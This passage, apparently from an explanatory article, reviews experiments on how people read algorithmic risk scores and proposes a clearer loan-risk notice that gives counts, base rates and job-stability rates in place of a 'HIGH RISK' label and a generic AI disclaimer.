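| Batastini and colleagues | Category or number | Large overestimates without a number | No difference | |
| Portela and colleagues | Category or number, probability or rank | | | No clear difference |
| Kim and colleagues | Hedged or plain answer | | Less agreement with the system | Better |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Explanation matched to the model's confidence | Better sense of which answers were right | | |
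| Engel and Grgić-Hlača | *Loomis* warning or none | | Confidence changed, decisions did not | No improvement |

Only Kim and colleagues found a clear gain in accuracy, and their participants were answering medical questions rather than judging people. For scores about people, the best-supported claim is only that a number prevents some of the misunderstanding that a category alone would cause.

### Changing the procedure instead

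Unlike a label, a change in procedure can give the reader new facts about the person. In the case of the invented lender's high-risk band, an officer cannot learn from any description of the 40% whether a particular applicant is more like the borrowers who repaid. Asking about the applicant's job can help, just as a document check can help after a doubtful age estimate. Both take time and require people to give up some privacy.

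Another option is to make officials judge the case before they see the score. The experiment by Portela and colleagues used this order, and people's revised estimates were generally more accurate than their first ones. The prison experts revised their estimates in 37% of cases and the data scientists in 13%. In discussions afterwards, participants said they slowed down and thought again when the tool disagreed with them. Some data scientists, however, had simply moved their figure halfway towards the tool's.

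The improvement looks smaller next to the control group, who never saw the tool's predictions and scored 0.65 in the second round. People who were going to see a probability scored 0.58 on their first attempt and 0.67 after revising. Portela and colleagues suggest that people who expected help may have put less effort into their first estimate. If so, much of the apparent improvement only made up for a careless first estimate. The control group had just 17 members, so the gap between the groups may also be partly chance. Either way, an official who has to write down a first judgement needs some reason to take it seriously, such as a colleague who will read it.

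### Rewriting a score notice

Suppose the invented lender's software shows loan officers this notice:

> AI risk assessment: HIGH RISK (40%). AI can make mistakes.

A better version would read:

> Our scoring tool placed this applicant in a band with 200 past borrowers. Of those borrowers, 80 (40%) defaulted before their loans ended and 120 repaid. The tool did not use job stability. In this band, 25% of borrowers with stable jobs defaulted, compared with 55% of the others.

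The new notice drops "high risk" because the prison experts and data scientists disagreed about what counts as high. It keeps the number because Batastini and colleagues found that people overestimated the risk without one. It also includes the group and the period. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical decision aids, explains that a sentence like "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" leaves out who the 10% describes.

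The notice gives the percentage first and the count only once. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* describes the same compromise for telling people their own risk of dying from the disease. Its researchers used mainly percentages but translated one into a count, because people react differently to the two. The notice gives the number who repaid as well as the number who defaulted, as the longer Static-99R texts do for reoffending, so that the officer does not picture only the 80 defaulters.

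The heading no longer includes "AI" because Mok and colleagues found that people think less of identical predictions when a model makes them. The notice still discloses that a tool produced the score. It omits a range because Rodriguez and colleagues found that a range did not change decisions. The lender could give the range in its staff guidance instead. With 200 borrowers, the 95% interval for the group rate would be about 33% to 47%.

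The sentences about jobs replace the disclaimer, because an officer who knows the two rates can check the applicant's job and adjust the figure in the right direction. The software should therefore ask for the job history and the officer's own estimate before it shows the notice. The lender could test the arrangement on old loan files by giving each version to half of its officers and counting how often their forecasts matched what the borrowers did.
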